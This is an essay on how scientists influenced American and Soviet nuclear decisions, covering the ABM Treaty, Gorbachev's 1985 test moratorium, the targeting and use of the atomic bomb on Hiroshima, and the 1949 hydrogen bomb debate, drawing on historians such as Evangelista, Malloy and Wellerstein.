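Scientists in the United States had meanwhile taken their case to the public. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited system called Sentinel, meant to protect American cities against a small attack from China. The following March, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat it with decoys and other simple measures. Both had advised the government in confidence for years. Other scientists helped organise residents near Chicago, Boston and Seattle who opposed having nuclear-armed interceptors in their neighbourhoods.

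Nixon responded in March 1969 by moving the planned defences away from the cities to protect missile bases, and renamed the system Safeguard. Scientists testified against it in Congress. On 6 August an amendment to stop the programme failed when the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew added his vote against the amendment.

The scientists lost, but the close vote probably made it easier for the president to sign a treaty prohibiting a nationwide missile defence. He could barely get money for a few sites, so he had little prospect of building a nationwide system and gave up less by agreeing not to. The vote would probably not have been so close if the scientists had not given doubtful senators technical reasons to oppose the president on a military question. The Vietnam War also contributed by making Congress much less willing to trust the Pentagon, and the suburban protesters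 would have objected to the missiles regardless of the technical arguments.

The scientists' defeat may even have helped to produce the treaty. Nixon's officials told Congress that they needed Safeguard as something to trade. The argument had some merit, though it also suited people who wanted the money. If one more senator had voted to stop the system, the Soviet Union might have had less reason to give up its own plans.

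### Why the Soviet Union signed

Formal talks began in November 1969. The Soviet negotiators now wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to concentrate on an ABM treaty and to accept some limits on offensive missiles. They signed both agreements a year later. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The United States withdrew in 2002.

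Adler and Evangelista can point out that Soviet officials used the stability argument in the talks, in private as well as in public, and that someone must have introduced them to it. But negotiators often adopt the other side's vocabulary when they want a deal. The Soviet leadership also had a simpler reason to stop American defences. Safeguard was technically ahead of the Moscow system, and the Soviet Union was adding offensive missiles quickly. If the leadership was worried about losing a race in defence, it would have asked for the same treaty even without being persuaded that defence was dangerous.

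Another explanation is that missile defences were expensive and technically weak. Both countries doubted that an interceptor could reliably hit a warhead, and missiles with multiple warheads were making the task harder. By 1971 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Kosygin also wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States. If they had already concluded that a useful defence was impossible, they could get the agreement by giving up almost nothing.

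Rani thinks the outcome depended on what technical advisers were telling the leaders. If all the advisers were pessimistic, the leaders would have accepted the treaty without Pugwash. If some still promised an effective defence, as Evangelista believes, the other motives were probably too weak, and the stability argument may have been decisive. Rani rates these possibilities as about equally likely. A reader of the study objected that this is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that Pugwash could have "very large effects". The objection seems right, because an even chance that the advice was necessary is too little to settle the case.

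The pessimistic advisers would have been scientists and engineers too. If they persuaded the Soviet leaders to give up on defence, scientists influenced the treaty by advising their own government in confidence. The evidence against Evangelista's view of Pugwash would then also be evidence that Soviet insiders had influence.

The governments' behaviour after the 1972 treaty is another reason for doubt. By the scientists' reasoning, a ban on defences should have removed much of the need for extra warheads. The United States had justified putting several warheads on one missile partly as a way to penetrate Soviet defences, yet it kept deploying such missiles after the treaty, and the Soviet stockpile grew rapidly. Both governments had accepted the scientists' conclusion about defence without acting on the reasoning behind it, roughly as one would expect if the treaty suited them for other reasons.

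We can't yet tell from the records which of these explanations is right. They show that Soviet scientists heard the American argument, that at least one important scientist probably changed his mind, and that several had the connections to pass it on. Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to the leaders, but this proves little, because few records of such conversations would survive even if they took place. The most useful new evidence would be technical assessments of the Moscow system from 1967 to 1970 and a record of what Brezhnev and Kosygin thought of them.

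### The testing moratorium of 1985

The treaty gave Soviet scientists a reason to write to their American colleagues in 1983. After Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked the Americans in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes how the committee reminded the Americans that they had once persuaded Soviet scientists to oppose it. The letter also embarrassed the American president, so it is not impartial evidence about the 1960s. But it restarted regular contact. Von Hippel, who then chaired the Federation of American Scientists, and Jeremy Stone replied that they wanted the treaty strengthened.

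Velikhov soon had much better access than any Pugwash scientist had had. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov became a close adviser. Gorbachev's first initiative on nuclear arms was to stop Soviet underground tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He first planned the pause to last until the end of the year, then extended it through 1986, although Reagan refused to join.

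In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) traces both the moratorium and Gorbachev's later proposal to eliminate nuclear weapons at least partly to scientists, physicians and other groups working across borders. Abrams agrees with Evangelista that neither came from creative thinking in the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. The *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, including Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views. Gorbachev may well have meant this, but leaders tend to give generous credit when they talk to admirers.

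The usual rival explanation is that American military spending under Reagan, and missile defence in particular, convinced Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could not afford to compete. Economic weakness surely made him want a less expensive rivalry, but it does not explain the moratorium very well, because stopping tests saved little money and a government under pressure could just as easily have tested more. Velikhov's committee had studied how to respond to the American missile defence programme, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that it recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. The scientists had some influence on how Gorbachev responded to American pressure.

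Propaganda is a better rival explanation for the announcement itself. The Soviet Union gave up little at first by pausing tests, and the choice of date made an American refusal look bad. Nikita Khrushchev had declared a moratorium in 1958, and Soviet governments had proposed test bans for decades, so Gorbachev could have found the idea in his own government's files.

The scientists' influence is much easier to see in the test-monitoring project that followed. American officials had long argued that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests, and the Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors. In October 1985 Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested placing jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test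 sites. Velikhov consulted colleagues, obtained government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. On 9 July 1986 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

It is hard to imagine the Soviet military proposing to allow American instruments around its test site, or the Foreign Ministry offering this to an environmental group before offering it to the American government. Without Velikhov and Cochran there might still have been a moratorium, but probably no American instruments around the site that summer. Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and do not test a rival account. The dates and the signed agreement nevertheless support them, whereas in the case of the ABM Treaty the documents offer no such support.

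The United States responded more slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop all but the smallest tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness for the vote. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. By then the case for testing new weapons was much weaker, so the seismic stations account for only a modest part of the result.

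### Why access worked differently in Moscow

Soviet scientists had fewer freedoms than American scientists but could sometimes achieve more. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, attributes this to the structure of the Soviet government. Outsiders found it very hard to reach decision-makers, but if they reached and persuaded them, the government carried out their ideas because few others could block them. After 1989 campaigners could say what they liked, but Gorbachev was losing control and they had to compete with many other interests, so they had less effect on policy. American scientists had always faced something similar, because everyone who disagreed with them could also testify, publish and organise.

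One success after 1989 is an exception to the pattern. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff publicised it in the *New York Times*. From 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and American reactors got roughly half their fuel from it. Neff's part is unusually easy to trace because he made the suggestion directly to an official who could use it. The sale would also bring money, eventually about $17 billion, to a country in deep economic trouble.

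## Hiroshima: was the use of the bomb still an open question?

In 1945 most scientists with views on how to use the atomic bomb lacked the access Thomas Neff had when he took his uranium proposal directly to an official able to act on it. They reached only General Groves, Stimson's office or one of their committees, and very little of their advice went on to Truman. Whether the advice could have changed anything depends on what officials had already decided when it arrived. Officials had hardly discussed whether to use the bomb, because they assumed they would, but in late July they were still arguing about where to drop it.

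### How Los Alamos came to design a bomb for cities

The first high-level American discussion of a target took place on 5 May 1943, at a meeting of the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project. According to *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy 2007), those present, who included Bush and Conant, generally thought the best target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. Others pointed out that the bomb should be dropped over water deep enough to keep the Japanese from easily salvaging it if it failed to explode.

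Los Alamos at first worked on bombs for both kinds of target. Oppenheimer, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that an air explosion would do little damage to ships, but an underwater one might damage them up to two miles away. By November 1943 the laboratory's Ordnance Division, under the navy captain William Parsons, was designing five different weapons. Oppenheimer thought this was too many and recommended postponing the underwater bomb. Parsons resisted, then gave way early in 1944. Apparently neither man consulted senior officials in Washington.

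That left a bomb that would explode high above the ground and spread its blast over a wide area. It could flatten wooden houses and light factories but would do much less damage to bunkers, armoured vehicles or warships. The aircraft also had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and from that height a crew could easily miss a small target. A large Japanese city suited the weapon for both reasons. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that he was thinking of a burst height that would wreck the largest possible number of "dwellings and factories".

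Parsons and Oppenheimer had also rejected a demonstration more than eight months before the Franck Report. In September 1944 Parsons told Groves that some "tender souls" at the laboratory were appalled by the destruction the bomb might cause, and that people in responsible positions had proposed inviting foreign observers to a test in the American desert. He predicted that the observers would be intensely disappointed, because they would see only a crater and a few sample structures. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that he agreed.

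### The Target Committee

Army Air Forces officers and Manhattan Project scientists first met as the Target Committee on 27 April 1945. *Target Committee Recommendations* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) describes the study that followed, which began with sixteen areas of Japan. The committee met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer presented the agenda, and eight of the twelve people at the opening session were civilian scientists.

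The Target Committee's members had to choose a burst height without knowing how powerful the bomb would be. The Target Committee (1945) noted that an explosion 40 per cent below the best height would reduce the damaged area by a quarter, as would one only 14 per cent above it, so it was safer to err on the low side. For the uranium bomb, the calculated heights were 1,550 feet if its power equalled 5,000 tons of high explosive and 2,400 feet if it equalled 15,000 tons. The members planned to use the lower setting unless they learned more before the attack.

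The Target Committee wanted a target inside an urban area more than three miles across, vulnerable to blast and unlikely to have been bombed by August. Kyoto and Hiroshima got the highest rating, followed by Yokohama and the Kokura Arsenal. Kyoto had a million people and was an intellectual centre, so the members thought its inhabitants would be better able to appreciate what the weapon meant. They also agreed that any "small and strictly military objective" should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the crew missed. Only Groves, Parsons and Oppenheimer received copies of the minutes.

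At its last meeting, on 28 May, the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It also decided to aim the first bomb at the centre of the chosen city and to ignore industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges.

The next day General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, told Stimson that he wanted to use the bomb first against "straight military objectives", such as a large naval installation. If that was not enough, he said, the United States could name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave before attacking them. Malloy finds that neither man yet knew what the Target Committee had agreed. When Groves met them on 30 May, they refused to approve his three cities, and Stimson objected particularly to Kyoto. So the day before the Interim Committee met to discuss the bomb, the War Department's two most senior men were still resisting the planners' targets.

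### The Interim Committee on 31 May and 1 June

The committee spent most of the morning of 31 May on relations with the Soviet Union. The idea of a demonstration came up informally over lunch. According to the Department of Energy, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a later attack would lose its shock. Lawrence wrote in August that Oppenheimer and Groves had insisted on attacking real buildings. His friend, the physicist Karl Darrow, remembered him saying that the scientists had debated the matter for about an hour, but Lawrence, replying after Japan's surrender, thought it was more like ten minutes.

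Marshall had left by the time the committee turned to targets in the afternoon. Stimson said they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a profound impression on as many inhabitants as possible. To do both, Conant suggested a vital war plant that employed many workers and was "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on such a target as soon as possible and without warning. In the notes quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the committee's members acknowledged that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision".

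Stimson took these recommendations to Truman on 6 June, ten days before the Scientific Panel reported on the alternative. He said he was trying to hold the air force to precision bombing because he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He added that he was a little afraid the bombers would leave too little standing for the new weapon to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

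Conant's suggestion probably made the attack easier for Stimson to accept, but it did not determine where the bomb fell. Groves's planners kept to what the Target Committee had agreed and left the exact aiming points to the airmen on the Pacific island of Tinian, who had help from the British scientist William Penney. For Hiroshima, the airmen chose the Aioi Bridge because its T shape was easy to recognise from the air and it was in the middle of the city. The explosion devastated the centre and left the main war plants on the outskirts largely untouched. Malloy found no evidence that Groves told Stimson or Conant that the plan differed from theirs. The scientists on the Target Committee had much more effect on the attack than Conant did, although his committee had far more prestige.

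### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton told scientists at the Chicago laboratory about the Interim Committee's conclusions on 2 June. Some of them then formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep its lead for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics, and that its safety would therefore depend on an international agreement. The report warned that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it on a city would struggle to persuade others to trust its promises.

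The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. It also argued that if no international agreement was possible, the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States should delay the explosion until it had a larger stockpile.

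Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering letter that set out his doubts. He warned that an unsuccessful demonstration would prolong the war and cost lives. He also thought that without a "military demonstration" it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required sacrifices. Stimson may never have read the report himself, and there is no record that anyone gave it to Truman. But the report did prompt the War Department to ask the Scientific Panel whether a demonstration would work.

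The public later read a milder version. When Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish in early 1946, Manhattan Project officials removed or altered several passages, some of them purely political. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, describes the changes and, in a later update, a sentence that he deciphered under the ink on the original. The scientists had feared that an unannounced attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". (He was not quite certain of the word "nascent".)

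### The Scientific Panel's answer

On 16 June 1945, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wanted the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask how they could all cooperate.

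Their closing disclaimer of any "special competence" outside physics weakens this finding. They could judge whether the bomb was likely to work and what an explosion in a desert would look like. Whether such an explosion would make Japan surrender depended on the politics of the Japanese government, about which they knew very little. They also gave only a few lines to the argument that mattered most to the Chicago scientists, that using the bomb would damage the chances of international control. They answered that some colleagues expected military use to improve those chances, and that they were closer to this view.

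The report went to the Interim Committee, but there is no evidence that Truman saw it. The committee accepted the report's conclusion on 21 June and repeated its own recommendation to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

The four physicists may have agreed less than their report implies. They acknowledged that their colleagues were divided but recorded no disagreement among themselves. Malloy describes the Panel as badly divided over whether military use was necessary and what it meant. He also reports that Lawrence apparently argued for a demonstration again at later meetings.

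The dates of those meetings are also uncertain. Schweber (2003), reviewing Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, reports that Herken dates one of the Panel's meetings to July 1945, later than historians had usually placed it. Schweber does not say which meeting it was. He thinks the new date changes how Oppenheimer's advice to use the bomb should be understood, because until the test of 16 July nobody knew whether the plutonium bomb's implosion mechanism would work. An adviser who thought a demonstration might fail in front of the enemy had a good reason to oppose it.

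However, the same was true in June, so the later date adds little to this reason. It matters more for the order of events. If the physicists were still discussing a demonstration in July, the Interim Committee had already accepted their advice against one, and the discussion came too late to influence that decision. The physicists were also within days or weeks of a test that would settle their main technical doubt. They could have asked to wait for the result, but there is no sign that they did.

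### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, tried to reach Truman directly in July with a petition. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding.

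Szilard agreed to send the petition through official channels. Compton passed it to the army, and Groves held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was still at Potsdam and never saw it. By 1 August it could hardly have had any effect, because on 25 July Stimson had approved the order to attack "after about 3 August". Groves's delay is good evidence that he did not want the petition to reach the president, but it does not show that Truman would have acted on it.

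### Three readings of the same advice

The argument that the Panel decided nothing rests mostly on the order of events. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb, and Stimson had told Truman, before anyone received the Panel's report. Compton said that from the beginning it had seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used". Groves remarked that the committee was there to show that the War Department had not decided alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Panel also had the job of calming discontented scientists. Officials told its members they could assure their colleagues that the Panel had had "complete freedom" to give its views. This evidence supports Sherwin and Bernstein.

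Other historians give the Panel more responsibility, because a demonstration was the one alternative the War Department asked it about. Stimson and Marshall both worried about killing civilians, and Ralph Bard soon came to favour a warning. The Panel's answer made it harder for them to challenge the plan, because arguing for a demonstration after 16 June would have meant contradicting four of the country's most eminent physicists. But the War Department's request does not show that officials would have accepted a different answer. They needed some reply to the Chicago scientists, and could have asked for that reason alone.

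A third reading is that scientists shaped how the United States used the bomb but not whether it did. The evidence for this is much better, because advisers at Los Alamos made choices that nobody in Washington had yet made. In 1943 the officials and scientists overseeing the project preferred a naval target. By the time Marshall suggested one again in 1945, Los Alamos had abandoned the underwater bomb and built a weapon that worked best against houses. Malloy does not think the scientists there were deliberately trying to choose the target. They wanted a working bomb soon, and their superiors were pressing them for one.

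Two other changes could have led officials to target cities anyway. American carrier aircraft wrecked the Japanese base at Truk in February 1944, and by the summer of 1945 little of the Japanese fleet was left to attack. In March 1945 the air force began burning Japanese cities, killing as many as 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid. Malloy points out that Los Alamos had settled on cities before the fire raids began, but after March the air force might well have proposed a city without the scientists.

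The burst height is a clearer case of influence. No general or politician had a view on whether the bomb should explode at 1,000 feet or 2,400, and the scientists' calculations settled the height and therefore how much of a city the bomb would destroy. Scientists also helped to establish the rule that a military target should have a large built-up area around it. These decisions about how to carry out the attack had enormous human consequences.

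### What Truman thought he had decided

Most of this debate assumes that scientists had a presidential decision to influence. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025) challenges that assumption. Wellerstein states the argument most strongly on the book's web page, which says that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and made a different decision that he did not fully understand. The Truman Library Institute's announcement of the book's prize, *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026), gives a milder version in which Truman had a role but not the central one.

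Truman did decide to keep Kyoto off the target list. Groves kept trying to restore it, and Stimson wanted Truman's support. Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that Stimson contrasted Kyoto with Hiroshima so strongly that Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base, and so believed he was sparing civilians. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children".

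In *A “purely military” target?*, Wellerstein (2018) found similar language in drafts of the radio speech that Truman gave on 9 August. Truman wrote the first draft himself and took part in the revisions. The second draft, written after the attack, called Hiroshima "purely a military base". The phrase was still in the fifth draft, which the speechwriters finished on or after 8 August. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson had shown Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city, and newspapers were reporting huge casualties. The delivered speech called Hiroshima "a military base" and said the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians only "insofar as possible".

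Wellerstein also points to a sample announcement, given to Truman before the attack, that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, although Nagasaki was not on the target list at the time. He thinks the second bomb, dropped on 9 August, surprised Truman. The next day Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority, and told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

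The documents also fit a less innocent explanation. Truman was preparing to defend the attack in public, so he had good reason to call Hiroshima a military base, whatever he knew. Malloy, writing eighteen years before Wellerstein's book, concluded that Truman was troubled about civilians but engaged in "a willing self-deception". The reports he received at Potsdam emphasised the cities' war industries, and it suited him to believe them. Truman also knew that Kyoto was a city and that his planners wanted to bomb it. On 6 June he had heard Stimson worry that the air force would leave the bomb without a "fair background". If he remembered that remark, he might have doubted that the target would be a naval base.

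Wellerstein's theory explains the private journal entry better, because Truman had less reason to mislead himself there than to mislead the public. It also explains why his language changed so soon after he saw the photograph. Malloy's theory fits better with what Truman had already heard in June. Wellerstein conceded in 2018 that his reading was "highly interpretive" and not conclusive. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book "a remarkable act of reading between the lines".

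Historians also disagree about Truman's role in the order to attack. Malloy, in *Four Days in May*, calls the order the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb, though Stimson personally approved it. In his 2007 article, Malloy wrote that Truman had presumably discussed it with Stimson and Marshall at Potsdam. Wellerstein distrusts that kind of inference. In an interview with the historian Will Thomas, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas 2026), he said that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order. He suspects that historians have filled such gaps with whatever makes sense in retrospect. But officials do not write everything down, and Truman met both men while they were settling the order's terms.

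Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's argument about 1945 and objected to other things. Ross found the treatment of the bombing rigorous but thought the book covered 1945 to 1950 too quickly and did not trace Truman's influence on later presidents. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, called the case about Kyoto strong. But he described Truman as deciding without actually choosing, a phrase from the political scientist Warner Schilling, whose work he thought Wellerstein should have cited. This differs slightly from Wellerstein's claim, since it leaves Truman responsible for assenting to a plan even if he never weighed the alternatives.

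If Wellerstein is even partly right, historians of scientific advice have paid too much attention to whether scientists reached the president. Groves described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". Scientists had to persuade Stimson, Marshall and Groves, and several had access to them. Szilard's petition did not reach Truman, but reaching him would have helped only if he had been willing to interfere.

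### If the Panel had backed a demonstration

If the four physicists had recommended a demonstration on 16 June, the Interim Committee would probably have rejected it. Byrnes, a member of the committee, disregarded the same physicists' unwelcome advice in August. The committee did change its mind on 21 June about telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, but that change, unlike a demonstration, did not use up a bomb or delay an attack.

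A demonstration would have done both, although the military disadvantage was small. On 10 August Groves expected another bomb to be ready as early as the 17th, and the invasion of Japan was not due until November. The political disadvantage was greater, because Truman and Byrnes hoped that using the bomb quickly would make Japan surrender before the Soviet Union entered the war in the Pacific.

Stimson was the best hope for a demonstration. He took Kyoto off the target list, on 21 July refused Groves's request to restore it, and won Truman's support, so he could overrule the planners when he cared enough, although in this case they simply attacked a different city. But Bush and Conant had failed to interest him in a demonstration in September 1944, and by June 1945 he wanted an undamaged target for the bomb.

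The Panel was probably right that a demonstration, such as an explosion on a barren island, would not have ended the war, since even the destruction of Hiroshima did not produce an immediate surrender. Japan offered to surrender only after the Soviet Union had attacked and a second bomb had fallen, three days after Hiroshima. Historians disagree about which of the three events mattered most.

This does not refute the Franck Report, which was more concerned with trust between the great powers after the war. But the chances of securing that trust were also poor. The report itself expected that without an agreement the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". A desert test would have shown Stalin, as Hiroshima did, that the United States had a working bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

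A recommendation for a demonstration could more easily have changed the terms of the attack. On 13 June Marshall told Groves that he preferred Kokura, which had a huge arsenal and was the most military of the proposed targets. At Potsdam Stimson questioned General Henry Arnold, the head of the air force, about targets on three successive days, partly out of concern about killing women and children. Arnold later claimed to have suggested a harbour. With the Panel's support, these men might have insisted on an explicit warning, or on the arsenal as the first target. An attack on Kokura would still have killed many civilians.

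An open disagreement between the Panel and the committee would also have been harder to keep from Truman. Somebody would have had to explain to him what the physicists wanted to avoid, and if he thought the target was a military base, he would have learned otherwise in June instead of on 8 August. His order of 10 August to stop the atomic bombing suggests that knowing this might have mattered to him. But by then Japan had offered to surrender, so he gave up much less by stopping the bombing than he would have by calling it off in June.

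## The hydrogen bomb: could different advice have changed Truman's decision?

Nobody asked Truman in 1945 whether to use the atomic bomb, but in the winter of 1949–50 his advisers asked him whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, and they disagreed in writing. The scientists who opposed it had an official committee, the support of the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman and three months to make their case, but Truman decided against them. Historians still disagree about whether better advice could have changed his decision.

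### The Soviet test and the campaign for the Super

On 3 September 1949 the air force learned that a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had picked up slightly more radioactivity than normal. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the air force sent up more aircraft to collect samples and a laboratory found the products of nuclear fission in them. Officials feared that some people would refuse to believe this, so they proposed that a panel under Vannevar Bush examine the evidence. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

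In 1945, most atomic scientists estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many officials had forgotten the estimate or had never known it.

The Super was barely a project at the time. Galison and Bernstein cite Teller's estimate that three senior physicists had spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. In August 1949 Teller himself put it last on a list of subjects for a meeting on weapons. But on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues in a memorandum to make "a quantum jump", with an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired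 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and sent it to Truman through the secretary of the National Security Council.

Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez had started a campaign of their own. On 7 October they went to Los Alamos, where Teller and others thought the bomb had a good chance of working if there was plenty of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen made in reactors. Three days later Lawrence and Alvarez told McMahon that for the first time they feared the United States might lose a war. They then visited the commissioners. Only the chairman, David Lilienthal, resisted, turning his chair to the window and refusing to discuss the bomb. Within a week McMahon warned the commission, in much the same terms as the physicists, that the Soviet Union might be ahead.

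Teller tried to recruit Hans Bethe, who seriously considered returning to Los Alamos. Bethe decided against it after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf. They agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world would no longer be one they wanted to preserve.

### The report of 30 October

The General Advisory Committee had planned to wait until December to make recommendations, because Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought the public's response to the Soviet bomb would matter more than the bomb itself. The campaign for the Super forced them to meet in October. The commission asked them whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them the Super's chief value would be psychological.

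Eight of the nine members attended. Several changed their minds within days. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to James Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. According to Lilienthal's diary, Fermi still thought on the Saturday of the meeting that the country had to explore it, and Isidor Rabi was on the same side. By Sunday all three opposed it. Conant had said that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", and Bethe, Rabi and others later named him as the leader of the opposition. Lilienthal told him that without his firmness the committee might well have favoured the Super. (Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.)

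The committee supported work on nuclear weapons other than the Super. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) called for studies of how to make more material for atomic bombs and for more work on battlefield weapons. It also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb made more powerful by a small amount of thermonuclear fuel. The members gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years if scientists worked on it imaginatively and together. Yet all eight thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort, and they asked the commission to declassify enough information for the government to explain this to the public.

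The advisers disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did. Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge and three others wrote that nobody should ever produce a Super. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no built-in limit. They argued that American atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply if the Soviet Union used a Super, and that by holding back, the United States could set an example that would put some limits on war.

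Fermi and Rabi used harsher language but recommended a less absolute policy. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to know it worked, and others would very probably detect the test. Fermi testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

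Galison and Bernstein find both opinions poorly argued. The majority thought the United States could safely renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did, while the minority's condition implied that the United States would need one if the Soviet Union had one. Neither group explained why it disagreed with the other, or why a committee that had accepted slow work on the weapon since 1947 now wanted to stop altogether. The members had only a weekend, but these gaps made their opinions easy for opponents to attack.

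### How many atomic bombs was a Super worth?

The committee met again at the start of December and kept to its position. On 5 December DuBridge, who was then president of the California Institute of Technology, sent Lilienthal a comparison of the Super with ordinary atomic bombs. It went roughly as follows:

1. A Super would release about 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. The area an explosion destroys increases with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super would destroy about 100 times the area.
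2. For any realistic target, however, thirty atomic bombs would probably do the job just as well.
3. Each Super would use as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs. Making its tritium would take up reactor time that could produce the material for four more. The price of one Super was therefore eight atomic bombs.
4. Thirty divided by eight is a little under four. After allowing for the extra time and effort, DuBridge estimated that a Super would be only two to three times cheaper for each unit of area destroyed.

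The second step makes the most difference. If the United States could have used the whole hundredfold increase in area, the advantage would have been more than twelve to one. McMahon told Truman it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might scorch. McMahon and DuBridge accepted much the same physics, but DuBridge doubted there were targets large enough to need such a bomb.

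DuBridge admitted that one bomb would be easier to deliver than thirty, but thought the bombers would need about the same escort either way. If an enemy delivered the bomb by ship, the United States would be at a disadvantage, because it had many more important port cities than the Soviet Union.

Even by these figures the Super was better value, so DuBridge could not reject it on cost alone. He also argued that it was useful only for annihilating large cities and would worsen America's moral position. The figures were soon out of date because they were for a design that nobody could make work, and the successful design of 1951 needed comparatively little fissionable material.

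### From a divided commission to a seven-minute meeting

On 9 November the five commissioners voted three to two against developing the Super. Lilienthal sent Truman their views with two spare copies, in case he wanted to show them to the secretaries of state and defence (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The weapon's supporters made more effort to be heard. Karl Compton, a member of the wartime Interim Committee, wrote to Truman the same day that the country must have the bomb if it was possible. McMahon sent a 5,000-word brief. Strauss wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

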